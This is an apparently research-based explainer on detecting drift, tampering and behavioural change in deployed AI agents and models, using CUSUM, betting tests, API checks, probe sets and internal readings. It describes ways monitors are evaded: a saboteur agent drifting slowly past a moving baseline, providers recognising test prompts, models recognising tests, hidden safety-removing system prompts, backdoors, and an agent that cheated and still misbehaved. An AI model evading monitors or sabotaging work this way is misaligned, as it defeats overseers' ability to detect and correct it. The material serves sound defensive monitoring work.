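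detection delay ≈ ln(1/α) / KL(q₁, q₀)

For a rise from 50% to 60%, KL is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201. Dividing ln 100 ≈ 4.61 by this gives a delay of about 229 cases. The table includes two other rises of 10 percentage points, one of them starting from 34%, the mismatch rate of ActGuard's forecasts.

| Mismatch rate | KL per case | Delay at α = 0.01 | Delay at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0.0703 | 66 cases | 98 cases |
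| 34% to 44% | 0.0214 | 215 cases | 322 cases |
| 50% to 60% | 0.0201 | 229 cases | 343 cases |

The shared-drive agent would reach 66 deletions in a little over two days and 229 in eight. The alarm is equally valid at both mismatch rates, but much faster with the more accurate predictor. Each mismatch triples the capital when mismatches are rare, but adds only a fifth when they make up half of all cases. Random errors therefore delay the alarm, even though a constant offset does not.

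Making the false-alarm limit α ten times smaller lengthens the detection delay by only half, because the delay depends on the logarithm of α.

### CUSUM and the cost of a long quiet period

These delays assume that the capital is still 1 when the change happens, but it usually shrinks before then. With rates of 50% and 60%, 1,000 ordinary cases would typically reduce it to about a billionth. The capital would then have to recover from that loss to reach 100, so the delay would be about 1,240 cases instead of 229. Vovk and colleagues describe this weakness and recommend such a test only for the early stages of monitoring.

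CUSUM avoids the problem by never letting the capital fall below 1:

Cₙ = max(1, Cₙ₋₁ × multiplier for case n)

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains CUSUM as a crowd of bettors. A new bettor enters at every case with a capital of 1, and the monitor follows the richest bettor. If the agent changes after 1,000 quiet cases, a bettor who has just entered has no losses to recover.

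The drawback of CUSUM is that its guarantee is weaker. New bettors keep arriving for as long as the monitor runs, so one of them will eventually be lucky and cause a false alarm. CUSUM guarantees only that the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least as large as the threshold. With a threshold of 100, the guaranteed average is at least 100 deletions, which is half a week of the shared-drive agent's work.

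An operator who wants an average of at least a year between false alarms needs a threshold of 10,400, the number of deletions in a year. The average delay is then about 132 cases for a rise from 5% to 15%, and 459 for a rise from 50% to 60%. No other method could detect these rises much sooner under the same conditions. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that when false alarms must be rare, ln(threshold)/KL is close to the shortest possible average delay, and that CUSUM achieves this delay if the operator knows both rates exactly.

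### Related cases and uncertain rates

The arithmetic assumes that cases are independent. This is hard to justify for a deployed language model because users adapt to its earlier replies, tools feed results back to it, and its context keeps changing (Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*).

Suppose the shared-drive agent decides once per job whether to ask, and then treats all the files in the job alike. With a baseline mismatch rate of 5%, one in 20 five-file jobs would produce five mismatches and raise the capital to 3⁵ = 243, well above the alarm threshold of 100. The operator should therefore count the whole job as one case.

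The guarantee holds even without strict independence, as long as the next case has a mismatch probability of at most q₀, whatever has happened before. Successive errors from a moving robot probably break even this weaker condition, which may be one reason CUSUM raised so many false alarms in Hong's simulations.

The operator also has to estimate q₀. If 50 of 100 baseline cases were mismatches, the true rate could easily be 55%. The average multiplier would then be 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 1.02, so betting on change would be slightly profitable on average even though nothing had changed. The capital would no longer tend to shrink, and a false alarm would be very likely if the monitor ran long enough.

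To be safe, the operator could set q₀ at 55% and keep q₁ at 60%. But if the true rate was 50% and then rose to 60%, the delay would be about 900 cases instead of 229. A longer baseline period reduces this extra delay because it narrows the range of plausible rates.

Other tests require less knowledge. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents versions of CUSUM that control false alarms without requiring independent cases or exactly known distributions. Zhou and colleagues replaced the unknown baseline with a sample of trusted cases. Their guarantee still assumes independent cases and becomes exact only as the sample grows. In their experiments, however, 30 trusted cases were enough to keep false alarms at or below the intended frequency.

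Another compromise is to choose the threshold from calibration runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method that applies a likelihood-ratio test within a single run. After each step, a verifier scores the run so far, and the test compares how well the scores fit successful and unsuccessful runs. According to the paper, a threshold chosen from calibration runs can be lower than 1/α, and so detect more failures. But the false alarm guarantee then holds only with high probability, because an unlucky set of calibration runs could give a threshold that is too low.

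A wrong guess for q₁ does less harm because it affects only the delay. A test designed for a rise from 50% to 60% would detect a rise to 90% in about 32 cases, while one designed for 90% would take about 13. A rise smaller than the test was designed for is a bigger problem. If the rate rose only to 55%, the capital would have almost no tendency to grow. Wang and Xie describe running several CUSUM tests side by side, each designed for a different change. The operator would have to raise the threshold because each added test creates another chance of a false alarm.

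Some runs are too short for any of these tests. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 100-turn tasks such as keeping track of stock in several warehouses. When the model's context held the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions became no harder. The main monitors averaged each measure over 20 turns, so they produced their first reading after most of this fall had happened. Şenol found that the monitors could detect only very large drops within one conversation.

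An operator also often can't measure accuracy without the right answers. Şenol therefore tested signals that don't need them, but these gave little warning. The models' reasoning remained fairly coherent as accuracy collapsed, and their repeated replies became more alike. To detect a decline early in a run, an operator needs a baseline from earlier runs and a signal known to change with the failure.

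### What a weak prediction adds

If an agent always makes the same prediction, its predictions add no information to a record of its behaviour. If an operator treats each of Gemini 3 Pro's early forecasts, which averaged 99%, as "success", the mismatch rate is simply the failure rate of 78%. If the agent's success rate fell from 22% to 12%, a test that counted mismatches would need about 138 tasks to detect the change, the same number as a test that ignored the forecasts and counted failures.

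When predictions do vary, the operator can recalibrate them by fitting a straight line to trusted data:

expected rate = a + c × predicted rate

The constant a removes a fixed bias, and c corrects predictions that vary too much or too little. Recalibration can make a biased forecaster look far better than it is. Kaddour and colleagues report that a similar correction reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts from 42 points to 1. But the correction kept the forecasts in the same order, so they were no better at separating successes from failures.

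After recalibration, the predictions' usefulness depends on the correlation r between predicted and measured rates, because the fitted line explains a fraction r² of the variance between conditions. Blandfort and Pawar's self-predictions from the exact test items had an r of 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variance. Using the measured behaviour of other models as the predictor gave an r of 0.53, which explains about 28%. Both correlations are averages over very different evaluations, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

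Even 28% may shorten the delay very little, because most of the variation in yes/no behaviour can be chance within each condition. The shared-drive agent asks much more often about documents (98%) than about temporary files (58%), yet this difference accounts for only just over a quarter of the variance in whether it asks. The number of cases a test needs is roughly proportional to the variance left unexplained, so the correlations above, if they applied here, would give these savings:

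| Information used by the test | Share of all variance removed | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall confirmation rate only | 0% | 500 |
| Recalibrated self-prediction, r = 0.24 | 1.6% | 492 |
| Recalibrated behaviour of other models, r = 0.53 | 8% | 460 |
| Measured rate for each kind of file | 28% | 358 |

The best result comes from sorting the agent's own log by kind of file, which requires no predictions from any model.

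A weak predictor also gives little protection when the mix of work changes. On average, a recalibrated predictor predicts a share r² of the change this causes in the confirmation rate. If a surge in temporary files lowered the rate by 12 points, the predictor would predict 0.7 points of the drop at r = 0.24 and 3.4 points at r = 0.53, and the rest would look like drift.

If an operator fits the line to only a few conditions, it can easily show a relationship that doesn't exist. With seven conditions, as in the airline evaluation, two unrelated sets of numbers would have a correlation stronger than 0.24, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

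A self-prediction would be most useful in situations missing from the log, but there the operator would also have to assume that a line fitted to familiar situations still applies.

### When the judge has changed

An error can also grow because the measurement of the behaviour has changed. The shared-drive agent's log records whether the agent asked before a deletion, but someone has to judge whether it tidied a folder well. Operators often leave that judgement to another language model, which its provider may update without notice.

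In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) built a test to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it evaluates. The test uses anchor items, a fixed set of replies that people have already rated (200 in the main set-up). After every five ordinary replies, the current judge rated one randomly chosen anchor, and a betting test tracked the gap between its rating and the human one. The system cannot alter the anchors, so a lasting shift in the gap means the judge has changed.

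A second betting test watched for a fall in the ratings of ordinary replies. Li's rule attributed the alarm to the system if only this test raised one, and to the judge if the anchor test raised one first or within a set number of replies afterwards. This waiting period, called the guard window, allows for the anchor test taking longer to raise an alarm.

Li tested the method on a dataset of assistant replies and a dataset of summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items in each condition. The change was a real switch from one version of Google's Gemini to a newer, slightly more lenient one. The table compares three tests that used the same anchor ratings. Each cell gives the result for assistant replies, then for summaries.

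| Test | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every rating | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, calibrated on unchanged streams | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| Betting test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The rolling test compares recent ratings with the baseline, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. With an anchor after every five items, a stream has up to 240 ratings to test, so the chance of a false alarm grows over the stream. In streams where the judge changed, 16 of 60 alarms for assistant replies and 10 of 60 for summaries came before the change. An operator who compares an agent's prediction error with its usual range every day, without correcting for the repeated checks, runs the same growing risk of a false alarm.

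The betting test was slow to detect such a subtle change, with a median delay of about 500 items for assistant replies. If a changed judge also lowers the ratings of ordinary replies, this delay can lead the rule to attribute the change to the system, because the system test may raise its alarm first. Li created this problem by telling the judge to score more strictly. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs on assistant replies with a guard window of 50 replies, and in 10 with a window of 300.

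The method can fail when there are too few anchors. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's ratings, used 50 anchors, and had the judge rate one after every 20 replies. In 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the system.

Even when the test correctly finds that the judge has changed, the system may have changed too. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter judge, the replies had also become worse. Li still counted "judge" as the correct answer in those runs, because ratings from a changed judge cannot show whether the replies are worse. The operator would have to correct the judge and then test the system again. Li also warns that human ratings can go out of date if people's idea of a good reply changes.

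### Finding the cause of an alarm

Anchor items test one part of the measurement while holding the others fixed. An operator can test every part of a prediction error the same way.

| What changed | Example on the shared drive | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Users store more temporary files | Compare the error separately for each kind of file | The mix has changed, but the error within each kind has not |
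| Agent | The provider updates the model | Give the agent the stored probe set again | It behaves differently on the same tasks |
| Predictor | Someone rewords the question that asks for a prediction | Put the stored questions to the predictor exactly as before and compare its answers with the stored predictions | Its answers have changed, or they match and only the new wording gives a different result |
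| Judge | The judge model receives stricter instructions | Have the judge rate the human-labelled examples again | Its ratings have moved away from the human ones |

Checking the judge first makes sense if it also scores the probe set, because a changed judge could make an unchanged agent appear to behave differently. More than one check may find a change, especially when the agent predicts its own behaviour, because retraining can alter both its predictions and its behaviour.

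The check on inputs fails for a kind of file the agent has never handled, because there are no earlier errors to compare with. A direct monitor of the inputs can still show that the work is new. In Vovk and colleagues' wine experiment, a monitor that measured how far each wine's chemistry was from the training examples raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. It did not use the quality ratings, so it could not show whether the predictions had become worse.

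Zhou and colleagues' monitor also describes the change. A language model reads the cases so far and proposes yes/no questions that might separate recent cases from earlier ones, and the monitor bets on those questions with each new case. When the researchers increased the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%, the monitor learned to use a question about whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere.

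They also tested it on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The monitor detected that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary material, which matched what rheumatologists had reported about the new version. A method based on numerical summaries of the text raised the alarm sooner, but the hospital's AI team found the monitor's descriptions more useful. Zhou and colleagues caution that a change the monitor describes may only be correlated with the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret it.

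The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a feature. If the mix of files has changed, the operator may only need new baselines. If the agent has changed without authorisation, recalibrating would hide the evidence, because the altered behaviour would then count as normal.

### Baselines that follow the drift

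A baseline that updates itself has the same problem. Suppose the shared-drive agent's confirmation rate falls by half a point a week, and the operator compares each week with the average of the previous four. The average gap stays at 1.25 points however long the drift continues. An alarm set at 7 points, about three times the normal variation in this comparison, would probably miss the drift for months. The rate would fall from 90% to 64% within a year. The average gap from a fixed baseline would reach 7 points after 14 weeks.

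Even a sudden change can become normal in this way. Vovk and colleagues' test ranks each new error among all the earlier ones, including those made after the switch to red wine. In one run with absolute errors, the evidence of a change stopped growing about 900 wines after the switch, because by then many of the earlier errors also came from red wine.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because it can raise alarms when agents are only learning what they need to. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation in which five agents running on GPT-4o-mini asked one another questions and stored the answers in memory. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as they learned, while one that used the previous 200 steps as its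 baseline raised few.

The researchers then turned one agent into a saboteur that answered other agents with a meaningless phrase increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The moving baseline clearly revealed the sabotage when this increase took 10 steps. When the increase was spread over 800 steps, the alarm limits moved with the sabotage and the monitor mostly missed it, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed low.

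Helm and colleagues also prove that, for any moving baseline of this kind, a sufficiently patient attacker can shift the system up to some limit without detection. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow attacks.

An operator can run both a moving and a fixed baseline. The moving one detects sudden changes without raising an alarm at every gradual improvement, and the fixed one shows how much the agent has changed in total. Someone then has to decide whether that change was learning or drift, and should replace the fixed baseline only after finding the cause.

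## Can tests from outside show that a deployed model has changed?

An operator can compare the current model with a fixed baseline, such as a record of prediction errors, the model's original weights, or its answers to a fixed set of questions. How much the comparison reveals depends partly on whether the operator can access the weights, a trusted copy of them, or only an API, the interface through which customers send prompts to a provider's model.

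### Checking the weights

An operator who holds the weights can record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, while the model is trusted, and recalculate it later to see whether the file has changed. With a cryptographic checksum such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep the same code. The check takes very little computation and almost never raises a false alarm.

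A matching checksum shows only that the file is the same. The shared-drive agent could still have a new system prompt or a poisoned memory. The operator can take a checksum of the system prompt too, but this doesn't work for a memory, which changes during normal use. A mismatch doesn't distinguish an attack from a harmless update, because both change the checksum.

The server may also be running a different file from the one the operator checked. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recommends trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a processor that can give a customer proof of which model is running. In the paper's tests, Llama 3 8B produced 15% less text per second when run this way with one request at a time, but only 3% less with 64 at once. The provider has to agree to offer this, and the customer has to trust the hardware maker.

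### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

If the weights are public, or the operator has kept a copy, a tester can send the same inputs to the copy and the deployed model and compare the answers. But two copies of one model rarely give identical answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers at temperature 0, which removes random sampling, and the answers never exactly matched those of a local copy. Calculations round differently on different chips and software, and their results also depend on which other requests the server is processing.

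The operator therefore needs a statistical test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the trusted copy as an outside predictor:

1. Send a prompt once to the deployed model and 100 times to the trusted copy.
2. Score every response with the trusted copy. For each token, find its position in the copy's list of likely next tokens, where 1 is the most likely, and average the logarithms of these positions.
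3. Work out what fraction of the copy's 100 scores are below the deployed model's score, splitting any ties at random.
4. Repeat for 100 prompts and test whether the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the two models are the same, the deployed model's response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so about 10 of the 100 fractions should be above 0.9. If 30 are, the deployed model is producing words to which the copy assigns lower probability.

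Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that sends only some requests to a different model. They varied the share of requests sent there from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Change to the deployed model | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt that removes safety limits | 86–90% |
| Weights stored with 4 bits each to save money | 39–64% |
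| Weights stored with 8 bits each | 5–13% |

For two of the three models, the test flagged 8-bit versions no more often than it flagged unchanged ones. It did better with fine-tuned models, detecting changes within the first pass through 500 training examples.

The test by Zhu and colleagues uses prompts from real conversations, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test and answer with the original model. However, they did not try it against a provider that knew the method. They also cut off every response at 30 tokens, so the test would miss a change that appears only late in a long task.

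### Testing through an API

With only an API, the operator can compare the model's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little from one request to the next, so the method averages them over several requests. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier replies, b̄ᵢ is its average in the recent ones, and n is the number of tokens, the difference is

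S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the method pools the earlier and recent replies, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates S.

The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. Their method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights once after one training example.

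It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights only about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Many APIs do not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, only 23% of the working endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only the text of the reply. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

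Suppose a model gives its two leading tokens scores of a and b. At temperature T, it chooses the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

If a model is choosing between two tokens with equal scores, it picks each 50% of the time. If a small change to the model then raises the first token's score by 0.01, the probability of picking that token rises to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At the lower temperature, a prompt that used to get two different replies now almost always gets the same one. If the first token's score had already been higher by 1, the model would have picked it practically every time at that temperature, both before and after the change, so the replies would not reveal the change.

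To find border inputs, the method sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that don't always get the same reply. It records 50 replies to each of five of these prompts, then collects three new replies to each whenever the operator wants to check the model. The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched.

The table compares these methods with two older ones. Here, AUROC is the probability that an altered model gets a higher difference score than an unaltered one. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

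| Method | What the API must return | Cost per year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | Text | $146 | 0.67 |

The result for border inputs comes from a wider set of models and alterations than the other three, so the AUROC figures are only roughly comparable.

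A provider could defeat either of the cheap methods by recognising the test prompts and returning stored copies of the old replies. It could also make the tests more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API.

### Changes in commercial services

Both methods have found apparent changes in commercial models whose names stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to test 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

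Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8 of them. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had started to answer requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a newer model twice that size.

These tests show that the outputs changed, but the cause may be harmless. In one of the 37 cases, the reply's tokens had changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had made a minor change to how it converted tokens to text. New chips or server software can also trigger an alarm. An operator who tests the model without the agent's system prompt will miss changes to that prompt. In three incidents in 2025, the version of xAI's Grok model on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt, which a checksum of the model's weights would not have detected.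 xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Some changes under an unchanged model name do affect behaviour. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone detected the faults, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Kaplan also cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

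An operator can use a cheap API test to decide when to run a more expensive test of behaviour. The two monitoring studies found about 0.9 and 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, so the operator would run the expensive test only a few times a year for each model.

### Measuring behaviour with a probe set

To tell whether behaviour has worsened, the operator has to choose which behaviour to measure and what counts as worse. For the shared-drive agent, the operator could send 200 deletion requests in a copy of the drive and measure how often the agent asks before deleting. The operator can run these probes at any time, without waiting for enough real deletions.

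Richter, He and colleagues (2024) describe an early method of this kind in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to an original model and a possibly altered one, scored each response for toxicity, and compared the scores with a betting test. The operator can set a tolerance so that small changes don't trigger an alarm. With no tolerance, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts, and gave false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs on unaltered models.

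Kaplan's method also includes a calculation of the smallest change it can detect. This matters because published studies often compare very low rates of bad behaviour. By Kaplan's calculation, distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model, far more than a handful of test questions can provide.

The main probe set had 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways. The acceptable answer was to decline resources, access or influence that the task did not need. A second set had 30 questions about whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and a third had 35 harmful requests that it should refuse. Another language model judged the answers.

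In Kaplan's null test, two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by 3 points, which is about what chance would produce. At the 5% significance level, the test gave a false positive in 2 of the 40 configurations for self-interest, 1 for accepting modification and none for harmful requests.

Kaplan then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Some answers were subtly harmful and the rest were correct, and the proportion of harmful answers was the measure of strength. Kaplan compared each model with a version trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

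The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the method would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the result varies by chance. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions, the same scaling as for the alarms described earlier.

For self-interest, the minimum was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, because nearly all its answers were then acceptable and varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. A better judge would hardly have helped, since the judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variation and most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

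### Drift that disappears when the model reasons

Kaplan tested Qwen with its written reasoning on and off. The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell, and how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions. The last column gives a measurement of Qwen's internal activity as a percentage of its value at the full dose.

| Harmful share of training | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading |
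|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points | 7% | 54% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers did not show the drift until 90% of the training data was harmful. At 75%, Kaplan could be confident that the change was at most about 3 points. That was correct with reasoning on, but the same weights showed a 30-point fall with reasoning off. Llama, which has no separate reasoning phase, fell 19 points at 75% and 31 at 100%.

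A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run of the 75% model, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of it, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning short. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the fall was 15 points, compared with 23 without the dots, but this difference is less certain.

Fewer than 2% of replies combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer, so Qwen did not seem to be planning bad answers and then concealing them. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also let its original safety training take effect again. Part of the effect comes from the scale, because nearly all answers are acceptable with reasoning on, which leaves little room for differences to show.

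An operator should therefore test a model with reasoning both on and off, especially if someone might later switch reasoning off to save money. The setting also matters for self-predictions. If the shared-drive agent reasons when it predicts its behaviour but not when it deletes files, its predictions might stay reassuring while its behaviour drifts, though Kaplan did not test this directly.

### Reading traits from internal activity

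The internal readings in the last column require access to the weights. Kaplan used a method and code that Nghiem and colleagues had published. For a trait such as power-seeking, the method compares the model's activity for responses that show the trait with its activity for responses that don't, and finds the direction that separates them. If d is that direction, with a length of 1, and h is the activity in one layer, the reading is

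d · (h after training − h before training)

averaged over 115 prompts. A large value means that training has moved the model's activity towards the pattern linked to the trait.

For Qwen, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with the dose from 25% upwards, long before the answers given with reasoning on revealed any drift.

But the readings also respond to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading by about twice the amount that harmful advice then added, even though the model's answers about self-interest did not become less acceptable. An alarm based on this reading alone would go off after an ordinary update. To interpret the reading, the operator needs to compare it with that of a second model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. Someone who did the fine-tuning can train this second model, but a customer can't if the provider changed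 the model without saying how.

The readings also vary between training runs. For some traits, two models trained on the same data with different random starting points differed by about 20% of the full shift. Varying the test prompts changed the readings by only 1–3%, so an error bar based on the prompts alone would be far too narrow.

### What a probe set can miss

A probe set can detect changes only in the kinds of behaviour its designers thought to include, and averaging the results can hide even those. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. The average across all seven fell by less than 3 points, which could have been chance, but the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. The operator should therefore look at each kind of behaviour separately.

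However often the operator repeats the test, it will also miss a backdoor with a rare trigger unless a probe happens to contain that trigger.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Judge models rated Kaplan's questions from 1 to 7 for how much they looked like tests, and the average was 6. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but this doesn't rule out deliberate concealment, which Kaplan did not test.

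Chat questions can also miss changes in how a model acts as an agent. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training on chat questions made its chat answers look good, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. All of Kaplan's main results come from chat questions, so they do not measure how much an agent's actions would have changed. A probe set for the shared-drive agent should therefore include real deletions in a copy of the drive.

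### How these tests compare with self-prediction

Kaplan rejects asking a model whether it has drifted, but some of Kaplan's questions still ask the model to predict what it would do, because a model in a chat can't send an email or take over a server. Kaplan compares these predictions with a reference model's answers, not with the model's own later behaviour, so they don't have to be accurate to reveal a change. The medical questions instead measure behaviour directly.

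| Method | What it covers | Access needed | Main cost | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Any change to the file | The weights | Almost nothing | That the server runs this file |
| Trusted copy | Changes in responses to the chosen prompts | The original weights and the deployed model's API | Running a second model | The copy |
| API change test | Most changes that affect the first token of a reply | An API, sometimes with log probabilities | From $0.14 to a few dollars a year | That the provider does not recognise the test |
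| Probe set | The behaviours the operator chose | The agent | Hundreds of responses per test, and a judge | The judge, and that the model behaves normally when tested |
| Internal readings | Traits with a known direction | The weights | A matched model trained on harmless data | That the direction reflects the trait |
| Self-prediction | Any situation the operator can describe | The agent, and a log of its behaviour | Little to ask, but much more to check | The agent's account of itself |

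The last row shows where self-prediction is weak. Cai and colleagues found that models asked for their own size, or whether their weights had been compressed, answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models also became much less accurate about their identity when a single line in the system prompt told them they were Llama. A test that compares outputs is harder to defeat this way, because a new false statement is itself a change in the output.

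If an operator has a trusted copy of the original model, self-prediction loses much of its advantage in untested situations, because the operator can invent a new situation and compare how the copy and the current agent respond. Self-prediction is more useful when the operator has no such copy and the situation would be too expensive or dangerous to stage, but then the operator can't check the prediction until the situation arises.

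## Can outside monitors catch an agent drifting during a task?

A probe set shows how an agent behaves on chosen test tasks, but an agent can also go wrong halfway through real work. Outside monitors look for this by reading a record of each step as the agent takes it, without questioning the agent. However, most of these monitors are designed to predict whether a task will fail, and an agent can drift and still complete its task.

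### Failure, drift and tampering

If the shared-drive agent can't open a damaged archive, its task fails, but the agent hasn't changed. If a provider's update makes the agent ask less often before deleting, it has drifted, even if it leaves every folder tidy. If a planted note makes it send a file to a stranger before it finishes tidying, someone has tampered with it, but the user's task still succeeds.

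Successful runs can contain misconduct. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 359 runs of retail customer-service agents against five rules, one of which limits where a refund may go. The agents broke a rule, or tried to, in 21 of 265 successful runs and 19 of 94 failed ones. A monitor that learns only from outcomes would treat those 21 successful runs as good behaviour.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests separately whether an agent oversteps its permissions and whether it makes the calls its task requires. The reasons for a failure are harder to label. Three language models that judged these reasons agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

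*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. In the study's preprint, *Technical Report* (2025), agents made investment decisions, and the researchers measured drift in both their actions and their failures to act, such as not selling shares that served a different goal. A monitor that looks for unusual steps could easily miss an agent that drifts by doing nothing.

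### Learning what a healthy run looks like

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, describes a monitor that works much like a robot's forward model. It is an outside predictor that forecasts the measurable features of the agent's next step:

1. Software turns each step into 43 numbers. Of these, 32 represent the text and four summarise the surprisal of its tokens. The rest record the kind of action, the time it took, the length of the output and any error.
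2. A group of small networks predicts the next step's numbers from the run so far. Dubey fits them only to healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds.
3. The monitor divides each number's prediction error by the usual size of that error in healthy runs. It then squares the results, takes the largest from each network and averages them.
4. A running total accumulates these errors, and the alarm goes off when it passes a threshold.

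The running total is a version of CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the error at step t, rescaled so that its normal level is about 0, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 6. In a normal run, the total keeps falling back to 0. If the agent gets stuck and zₜ rises to 2, the total grows by 1.5 a step and reaches the threshold in four steps.

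The monitor keeps separate totals for text, surprisal and actions, and uses the highest. Averaging all 43 numbers could hide a change in the four surprisal values, just as averaging hid the clearest signal from the model car with socks on its wheels. Dubey sets the threshold so that about 5% of a separate group of healthy runs would cross it.

### What the monitor detects

Dubey tested this monitor and several others on 2,823 runs by three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, deliberately introducing faults into many of the runs. The table shows how often the main monitor detected each fault across nine collections of runs.

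| Fault | Faulty runs detected, lowest to highest collection |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17–100% |
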